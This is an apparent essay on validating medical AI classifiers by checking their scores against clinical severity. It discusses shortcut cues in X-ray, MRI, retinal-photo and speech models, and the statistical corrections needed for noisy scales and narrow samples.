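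A fairer baseline would pair each patient's attribution map with another patient's severity grades. If the correlation hardly fell, the maps would show only where lungs are, or where COVID-19 usually does damage. Researchers could also use only the six regions and test whether, for example, attribution to the lower left lung is higher in patients whose lower left lung is worse.

This network was trained on severity, not diagnosis, so its success would not validate a diagnostic classifier. But the same comparison would work for a diagnostic classifier, and would be especially useful there. An artefact that accompanies severe illness, such as the use of a portable X-ray machine, can produce a correlation with the total score, but there is no obvious reason for it to correlate with which part of which lung is worst.

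Khakzar and colleagues also compared two classifiers for eight chest conditions, one of which was trained with extra weight on positive cases. Their AUCs were almost identical (.790 and .788), but the weighted classifier's attribution maps overlapped more with the areas that experts had marked. The overlap (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) averaged .065 for the weighted classifier and .024 for the other. Both figures are low, perhaps partly because of the attribution method. In a comparison of seven methods on the same set of X-rays, the average overlap ranged from .025 to .189. A poor match can therefore mean that the model uses the wrong cue or that the attribution method missed the right one.

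### Building the symptoms into the model

Researchers can build a model that bases its decision on scores for named symptoms, rather than explaining the model afterwards. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) did this with Reddit posts in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. They trained nine detectors, one for each PHQ-9 symptom, on posts that matched phrases such as "can't sleep". They then kept the detectors unchanged and trained a second model to identify depressed users from the nine symptom scores for each post.

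For comparison, they trained an unconstrained model on the full output of BERT, a general-purpose language model. A third version used the nine symptom scores and one extra feature that could learn anything useful. The table shows AUCs for models trained on TRT, a dataset in which "depressed" users came from a depression forum and controls from a general question forum. In the other two datasets, eRisk and RSDD, depressed users had reported a diagnosis.

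| Model | TRT | eRisk | RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine symptoms | .92 | .85 | .78 |
| Nine symptoms and one free feature | .95 | .80 | .59 |
| Unconstrained | .98 | .84 | .66 |

The unconstrained model was the best on TRT but much worse than the symptom model on RSDD. A single free feature removed the symptom model's advantage. One would expect this if the less constrained models had learned to tell two forums apart, which didn't help elsewhere.

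The advantage was not consistent, however. The model using symptom scores had a clearly higher AUC in two of the six pairings of training and test datasets, a lower AUC in one, and an AUC within .01 of the other model's in the remaining three. The constraint seems to help most when the training data contain a strong shortcut.

A feature also may not measure what its name suggests. On 100 hand-labelled posts, the detector for anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure) reached an F1 of .54. Of those posts, 75 showed the symptom, so if the F1 is for detecting the symptom, labelling every post positive would have scored .86. Nguyen and colleagues mention errors such as counting "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom.

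None of these datasets contained clinical severity scores, so better transfer is evidence of less reliance on one dataset, but not of a link with severity. Researchers could test for that link much more precisely with item scores, by running the nine detectors on text from people whom a clinician had rated on the same nine symptoms and computing all 81 correlations between detectors and ratings. Each detector should correlate more with the rating for its own symptom than with the others, so the sleep detector should correlate most with the sleep rating. General distress or a habit of writing long posts could raise all 81 correlations, but neither would by itself make the nine matching ones higher than the rest.

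Single scale items are noisy, which limits what such a test can find. Symptoms also occur together, so even unmatched symptoms will correlate, and the test must compare those correlations with the correlations between matching symptoms.

### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence

Many papers list the features that mattered most to a model and point out that they make clinical sense. For example, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SGC-RML*, used the clinical records of patients with Parkinson's disease to predict their score on the motor part of the UPDRS 12 months later. Their model condenses each visit into seven groups of symptoms and a measure of data quality. It then assigns these eight attention weights, which add up to 1 and control how much each one feeds into the prediction.

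Slowness of movement received 39.8% of the attention, tremor 36.8% and motor fluctuation (symptoms that come and go) 18.7%, about 95% in total. Wei and colleagues say this is consistent with clinical knowledge, but caution that attention weights are "explanatory hints rather than causal evidence" and that they cannot strictly rule out spurious correlations.

There are two good reasons for that caution. First, the records include current UPDRS scores, and the motor part of the UPDRS grades slowness and tremor directly, so a model that mostly carried the current score forward would also weight those symptoms heavily. Second, a version of the model without these attention weights was almost as accurate, with an average error of 4.586 points compared with 4.579, so the weights can't have contributed much to the full model's accuracy.

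The paper reports a weight of only .003 for gait, although one passage lists gait among the three dominant symptoms and the motor part of the UPDRS also grades it. The paper attributes the low weight to gait being underrepresented in that part of the scale. A high weight would also have counted as agreement with clinical knowledge, which shows how easily a plausible account can fit any result.

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, reviewed 65 studies that had used graph neural networks to classify psychiatric disorders and reported which brain features mattered. The features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder. Only six studies used objective measures to check how robust their features were. Researchers usually cited earlier papers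 that had reported similar features.

Researchers can easily find agreement with earlier papers when those papers have implicated much of the brain. Suppose a scan is divided into 116 regions, as in one common atlas, and earlier research has linked 40 of them to a disorder. Five regions chosen at random would include at least one of the 40 about 88% of the time. A researcher who discusses only the matches could make almost any list of regions look plausible.

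Some attribution methods also produce detailed, convincing maps that reveal little about the model. Chan and colleagues describe two checks for this: replacing the trained network with one that has random weights, and randomising the diagnostic labels. The map should change in both cases. If it doesn't, it probably reflects the structure of the image rather than what the model learned from patients.

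Severity data make an explanation easier to disprove, and therefore more informative when it holds up. The claim that the model uses the hippocampus, a region that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, is vague and describes an average. A more specific claim is that the hippocampus contributes more to the score in patients with worse memory, and that its contribution is less closely related to their language problems. This claim makes a prediction about individual patients that could easily fail. Researchers should choose the cue and the matching scale item before they look at the attributions, because ten cues and ten items give 100 correlations to choose from.

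### Removing the cue

Attribution only estimates what a model uses. A more direct approach is to change the suspected cue and observe the effect:

1. Choose a cue and predict what will happen without it.
2. Remove or alter the cue in held-out data, and change as little else as possible.
3. Run the same trained classifier on the altered data. Record how far the patients' scores fall and how their correlation with severity changes.
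4. Repeat this with a control alteration of similar size that leaves the cue alone.
5. Bootstrap the patients to get an interval for the change in the correlation.

Removing a cue can change the classifier's scores without changing their correlation with severity. For example, if a clinic recorded every patient with the same humming microphone, removing the hum may lower all their scores equally and leave the correlation among those patients unchanged.

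Removing an irrelevant cue can raise the correlation. Suppose slowness of speech and room noise are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a patient's score is .6 times the slowness plus .8 times the noise. If slowness correlates .50 with severity and noise doesn't correlate with it, the full score correlates .30 with severity. Removing the noise raises this to .50, and removing the slowness lowers it to 0.

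A fall in the correlation therefore identifies a cue that links the score to severity. Researchers still have to judge on medical grounds whether that cue is a symptom, as they do with statistical adjustment.

Finding no change after removing a cue is also hard to interpret, because the model may have other cues that carry the same information. When Nguyen and colleagues removed one symptom at a time from their depression model, F1 fell by .17 without self-harm, .13 without fatigue and only .04 without sleep. Sleep may matter little to the model, or the fatigue detector may have supplied the same information. Khakzar and colleagues had the same problem with X-rays. Their original method marked two badly affected regions that were sufficient for a prediction. A modified version searched for everything that had to be deleted before the prediction failed, and it marked other regions as well.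 It therefore helps to remove related cues together, and also to keep only the suspected cue and measure how much of the correlation remains.

Altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. If researchers cover part of an X-ray with a black square, the square itself may change the score. If they cut every pause from a recording, the joins may produce clicks and the speech may sound unnaturally hurried. Smaller alterations are usually better, such as shortening a patient's pauses to the length typical of controls. Researchers can also lengthen the controls' pauses by several amounts and check that their scores rise with each increase. The control alteration in step 4 also helps, since clicks away from the pauses should not affect the correlation if it depends on the pauses.

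Another solution is to train a new model on altered data, so that the alterations are no longer unfamiliar. However, this only tests whether the cue is necessary. The original model may have used the cue even if the new model does as well without it.

### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's disease

Removing one cue can add another. Brain imaging software often deletes the skull and everything else outside the brain before the scan is given to a classifier. This "skull-stripping" prevents the classifier from using the neck or scalp, but *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) points out that it also creates a new sharp edge around the brain. The software may trace that edge differently in patients and controls.

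Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, followed this up with 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 controls of similar age and sex. To remove the texture of the brain tissue, they turned every point of the scan either black or white, depending on whether it was brighter than a threshold. This leaves shapes but no shades of grey. They trained a separate network for each type of image, up to 30 times each, and obtained these average accuracies:

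| Image | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the texture from skull-stripped scans made little difference to accuracy. With the low threshold, the image was little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Attribution maps for the skull-stripped scans also concentrated on the brain's edge. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping makes networks rely more on the brain's outline, an artificial cue, and less on changes in the tissue.

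The experiment is good evidence that a network doesn't need texture, but weaker evidence about what the original network used, because the researchers retrained for every type of image. Calling the outline a shortcut is even more questionable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so an accurate outline contains a real sign of the disease, and the researchers themselves describe brain volume as a well-established feature. Whole-head images with the high threshold, which brought out the fluid-filled spaces and the hippocampus, reached 78.0% without skull-stripping, so high contrast at informative edges may have mattered more than the artificial edge.

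The outline could reflect both real shrinkage and software errors, and classification accuracy can't distinguish them. Comparing the networks' outputs with clinical severity might help, but the study did not do this, although MMSE scores were available for 111 of the patients. If the silhouette network's score correlated with the MMSE among patients as strongly as the original network's score did, texture would not be needed to explain the original correlation.

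To find out whether the silhouette reflects shrinkage, researchers could strip the same scans with a second program, or correct the outlines by hand, and run the trained network again. Real shrinkage should still be visible in the new outlines, so the correlation with the MMSE should largely remain. If it disappeared, errors by the first program would be a likely cause, but the network might also be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of outline. Testing the network on the original outlines with random changes of the same size would help distinguish these two explanations.

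## Reading a weak or conflicting result

A severity check may find a correlation near zero, or it may succeed on one scale and fail on another. Noisy scales, narrow samples and chance can all hide a real relationship, so such a result doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is at fault. For example, in a study of autism and photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, the models diagnosed autism perfectly but graded severity moderately well on one scale and failed on another.

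### A perfect diagnosis and two severity scales

*Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used 1,890 retinal photographs from 958 children and teenagers, half of them autistic. Screening from such photographs is plausible because the retina and the brain develop from the same tissue, and earlier studies had reported that one layer of nerve fibres in the retina is thinner in autistic people.

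The researchers trained one model to tell autistic children from typically developing children. They trained two more, on autistic children only, to tell severe autism from mild or moderate autism. One used the ADOS-2 calibrated severity score, with a cut-off of 8. The other used the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS-2), a questionnaire that a caregiver usually fills in, with a cut-off of 76.

| Task | Photographs | AUC | Accuracy |
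|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic or typically developing | 1,890 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Severe or milder, by ADOS-2 | 305 | .74 | 66% |
| Severe or milder, by SRS-2 | 556 | .44 | 48% |

Kim and colleagues suggest trusting the ADOS-2 result over the SRS-2 result. The ADOS-2 should reflect severity more accurately because a trained professional takes ample time to administer it, while a caregiver completes the SRS-2 in a few dozen minutes.

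Measurement error in the SRS-2 may explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. Errors in a scale pull the AUC towards .50. The SRS-2 would have to be only about a quarter as reliable as the ADOS-2 for errors alone to lower the AUC from .74 to even .62. A narrow range of severity doesn't explain the gap either, because the model failed on the scale with the wider spread. The SRS-2 scores had a standard deviation of 17.7, compared with 10 in the general population, while the ADOS-2 scores had one of only 1.3 on a ten-point scale.

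Chance probably contributed more than the paper suggests. The paper gives a 95% interval of .67 to .80 for the ADOS-2 result. But the 305 photographs came from about 155 children, so the 15% test set held about 23 children. With that few, an AUC of .74 has an interval of about .53 to .95. The published interval is about as narrow as 230 children would give, so the calculation may have counted each child ten times, once for each model trained. When Kim and colleagues divided the data differently, they reported much wider intervals, such as .52 to .90. Calculated for 23 children, the SRS-2 interval is about .26 to .62, so the two results are only just distinguishable.

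The ADOS-2 labels were also sensitive to small rating errors. The scores had a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so roughly half of the scored children would have had a 7 or an 8, and a one-point error could move them across the cut-off.

### What the diagnosis model may have detected

The hospital recruited the autistic children between April and October 2022. The photographs of typically developing children came from its eye department's records from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these photographs had panels of text with details such as the examination date, so the researchers cut off the top and bottom tenth of every image before training the diagnosis model. Cropping removed the panels, but their presence shows that the two groups' files were produced differently.

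The rooms reportedly differed as well. In January 2024 the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reported, quoting the study, that the autistic children's sessions took place in "a space dedicated to their needs", while the other children went to a general eye examination room. The website concludes that the model had learned to recognise the setting, and adds that a model that really detected autism should have found at least one undiagnosed autistic child among the controls.

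That last argument is weak. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 36 children is autistic. If a fifth of autistic children have no diagnosis, a test set of about 72 controls would have only about a one in three chance of including an undiagnosed autistic child.

The size of the difference is a better reason for doubt. An AUC that rounds to 1.00 means that the two groups' scores were at least 3.6 standard deviations apart, assuming normal distributions. Few biological differences between people with and without a psychiatric diagnosis come close to that, but two cameras can easily differ that much. The model was also still perfect when the researchers trained and tested it only on four-year-olds. A model would normally need many more examples to learn a subtle sign of autism than to learn an obvious difference between cameras.

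Kim and colleagues point instead to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Their heat maps highlighted it, and the AUC stayed at 1.00 when the model was given only the 10% of the image that contained it. They connect this with the thinner nerve fibres found in earlier studies. But the optic disc is also the brightest part of most retinal photographs, so differences in exposure, colour or sharpness would show up there too. The experiment also doesn't establish that the model needed this part of the image, only that it was enough. The researchers could have repeated the experiment with a patch of the same size from elsewhere in the retina. If the AUC had stayed at 1.00, the anatomy of the optic disc could not have explained the result.

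A later ADHD study by an overlapping team had a similar design. According to the ADHD Evidence Project's *The Retina as a Mirror* (2026), a critique of that study, the team recruited 323 children with ADHD in 2022 and took photographs of 323 controls from 2007 to 2024. The AUC was .969 for ADHD against controls but only .63 for ADHD against autism. One would expect this pattern from a model that relied on the setting of the photographs, if the team photographed both patient groups in the same setting. The pattern is not conclusive, because ADHD and autism often occur together and might affect the retina in similar ways. The critique also points out that children who visit an eye clinic often have eye problems, such as severe short-sightedness, which stretches the retina. Kim and colleagues excluded several eye diseases, but their list of examples does not include short-sightedness.

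Near-perfect results for autism in brain imaging have also fallen sharply under stricter testing, though for different reasons. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026) audited a method with a reported accuracy of .999 and found five routes by which information leaked from the test data. When all five were closed and the model was tested on data from imaging centres not used in training, the AUC was .648.

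No independent team seems to have replicated the retinal result, yet people still cite it as settled. In Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*, a prize-winning student says existing studies "have already achieved close to 100 percent accuracy" in distinguishing autistic from neurotypical people. The AUC of 1.00 is much more likely to come from differences in how the hospital took the photographs than from a sign of autism in the retina, although nobody has tested this directly.

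### The severity check that nobody ran

The severity results do little to settle this dispute, because they came from separately trained models. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the *diagnosis* model gave higher scores to more severely autistic children.

The models apparently relied on different information. The diagnosis model needed at most 10% of the image, while the ADOS-2 model needed 70% of it to reach an AUC of .70. If autism altered the optic disc and severe autism altered it more, one would expect the ADOS-2 model to need only the same small area.

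A difference between rooms can't explain the ADOS-2 result if all the autistic children were photographed in the same room. Photograph quality might explain it, because a child with severe autism may find it harder to keep still and look at a target, which would blur the image or shift its centre. Researchers could check this by asking someone who doesn't know the ADOS-2 scores to grade the sharpness of each photograph.

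Kim and colleagues describe retinal changes as apparently proportional to symptom severity, and their diagnosis model could be used to test this. They cite an earlier study in which the nerve fibre layer was thinner in the group with the higher average ADOS score. Suppose typically developing children would average 1 on the calibrated scale, the lowest possible score. The autistic children averaged 7, so a gap of 3.6 standard deviations in classifier score between the groups works out at about .6 standard deviations per point of severity. Multiplying this by the 1.3-point spread in severity among the patients gives a predicted correlation of about .79 between classifier score and severity. If the ADOS-2 has a reliability of .80 in this group, the observed correlation should still be about .63.

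The researchers had ADOS-2 scores for 241 autistic children, which is more than enough to detect a correlation of that size. They would need held-out scores from before the conversion to probabilities. A correlation near zero would contradict the idea of proportional change, but it would not by itself prove that the model had detected the camera, because some real signs of a condition don't vary with severity.

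### How noise and narrow samples shrink a correlation

Random error in either measure lowers a correlation by an amount that researchers can calculate. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of scale)

If the true correlation is .50 and the reliabilities are .70 for the classifier score and .80 for the scale, the observed correlation will be about .50 × √(.70 × .80) = .37. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(.70 × .80).

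This correction deserves some suspicion because it makes every correlation larger. It also widens the interval around the estimate. With 100 patients, the interval around an observed .37 runs from about .19 to .53 before correction and from .26 to .71 after. If researchers underestimate the reliabilities and put both at .50, they will overcorrect .37 to .75. The correction can't turn a null result into a meaningful correlation, since an observed .02 becomes only .03.

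Many papers report a scale's reliability as internal consistency, which measures how well its items agree with one another. This ignores differences between raters and between days, so it is usually too high for this purpose. For the classifier score, the best estimate comes from recording the same patients twice within a few days, in different rooms if possible, because a score that depended on the microphone could look very reliable if both recordings were made in the same room.

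A narrow range of severity weakens a correlation even when both measures are perfect. If a trial admits only people with severe depression, the differences in severity among them are small compared with everything else that affects the classifier score. With *u* as the standard deviation of severity in the study divided by its standard deviation among patients in general, the formula is:

restricted correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

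For a correlation of .50 and half the usual spread, this gives .25/√.8125, or about .28. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that the scatter around the line is constant, and that the study selected people by severity alone. Researchers who use it in reverse should take the wider spread from a broad sample of patients, not from one that includes healthy people.

The two problems also make each other worse. When true severity varies less, the scale's errors stay the same size, so a scale with a reliability of .80 in the full range has one of only .50 when the spread of true severity is halved. The table shows what happens to a true correlation of .50, and how many patients a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting what remains:

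| Conditions | Expected correlation | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| No error, full range | .50 | 29 |
| Reliabilities of .70 and .80, full range | .37 | 54 |
| No error, half the spread | .28 | 100 |
| Reliabilities of .70 and .80, half the spread | .16 | 310 |

A study of 40 patients under the last set of conditions would detect the relationship about one time in six, so a null result would be almost no evidence against the classifier.

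### Signs that do not grow with severity

People with Down syndrome usually have an extra copy of chromosome 21 in all their cells, but their abilities vary widely. A classifier that counted chromosomes in a cell sample would identify nearly everyone with the condition, but its score would not rise with the degree of disability.

Other signs rise early and then level off. In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid builds up in the brain mostly before people have obvious symptoms. A model that detects amyloid may therefore separate patients from healthy people far better than it ranks the patients by MMSE score. A sign can also reflect a lasting vulnerability and so remain after a patient recovers.

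Researchers can excuse any null result by saying that the classifier detects an all-or-nothing sign or a lasting vulnerability, so this explanation is weak unless it leads to a prediction that could fail. An all-or-nothing sign should still be there when another hospital examines the same patients with different equipment. A lasting vulnerability should show up between episodes of illness and perhaps be more common than usual in patients' healthy relatives. It helps if researchers state what kind of sign they expect before they compute the correlation with severity, because anyone who has already claimed that a sign is proportional to severity can't use this explanation when the correlation turns out to be zero.

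### When the scale is wrong

Severity scales are less accurate than their use as a reference standard suggests. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, compared three of them with a structured diagnostic interview. The study included 550 telephone interviews with 267 people who were in hospital for depression or had recently left. The person met the criteria for major depression at 28% of the interviews.

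The team also trained a model on the sound of the patients' voices, without using their words. Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hamilton scale, above 7 | 73% |
| Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, rated by a clinician, above 5 | 74% |
| PHQ-9, above 9 | 73% |
| Speech model | 66% |
| Speech model and scales combined | 73–76% |

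The scales did better than the speech model, and adding speech to them hardly helped. But they still misclassified about a quarter of the cases. The PHQ-9's 73% is well below the 88% often quoted for the same cut-off, probably because many of these people were partly recovered. Someone who still sleeps badly after an episode of depression can score above a cut-off without meeting the criteria for the disorder. A diagnostic interview can also be wrong, so some of the apparent errors may have been the interviewer's.

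Errors of this size limit how well a classifier and a scale can agree. The speech model had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 62%. If a scale had 73% for both, and the diagnosis were the only thing linking the two, their yes-or-no results would correlate only about .12, even though both detect depression better than chance. Full scores would preserve more information, and lingering symptoms might also raise the agreement.

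When a classifier and a scale disagree, a third measure can help show which is right. If the errors of the speech model and the scale were unrelated, the speech model would be right in about 42% of their disagreements, compared with about 27% for a classifier that had detected nothing. Bauer and colleagues had the diagnoses needed for this comparison, which would be more informative about the speech model than its correlation with the PHQ-9 alone.

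### Telling an innocent null from a damaging one

Researchers should estimate the correlation they would expect if the classifier measured a real sign of the illness, given the reliabilities of both measures and the range of severity in the sample, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Yamashita and colleagues' depression classifier had a correlation of .004 with severity among 185 patients, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was .15. With reliabilities of .70 and .80, an observed correlation of .15 corresponds to a true correlation of about .20, so measurement error of that size can't explain the absence of a strong correlation. The null result for negative symptoms in schizophrenia had an upper limit of .34, which at the same reliabilities is compatible with a true correlation of about .45.

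It also helps to check whether any other measure correlates with the severity scale in the same patients. Kim and colleagues had both ADOS-2 and SRS-2 scores for 241 children. If the two scales hardly correlated with each other, a classifier score that correlated with one could easily fail to correlate with the other. Suppose the scales correlated at .30, and a classifier score correlated at .50 with the ADOS-2 and was related to the SRS-2 only through the ADOS-2. Its expected correlation with the SRS-2 would be .15. But if the scales agreed well with each other and the classifier score agreed with neither, the scales would be an unlikely explanation for the weak result.

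When two scales conflict, it matters whether the researchers named their main scale in advance, because afterwards they can nearly always find a reason to prefer the one that agreed with the classifier. A professional's rating on the ADOS-2 may be more accurate than a caregiver's on the SRS-2, but a caregiver sees the child every day, and in this study every autistic child had an SRS-2 score while only half had an ADOS-2 score. If the researchers had named the SRS-2 as their main scale, they would have reported that the classifier failed to detect severity.

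A null result casts the most doubt on the classifier when it separates patients from controls almost perfectly and the two groups' data came from different sources. Noise in the classifier score is then unlikely to explain the null result, because a very noisy score could not separate the groups so well. The remaining explanations are that the severity scale is faulty or too narrow, that the classifier detects a real sign of the condition that doesn't vary with severity, or that it detects an artefact of the different data sources. More severity data won't distinguish between the last two.

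To test whether the model detects autism or the setting of the photographs, researchers could photograph 20 typically developing children in the same room and with the same camera used for the autistic children, then run the finished model on the images. It should label almost none of them autistic if it detects autism, and almost all of them if it detects the setting.
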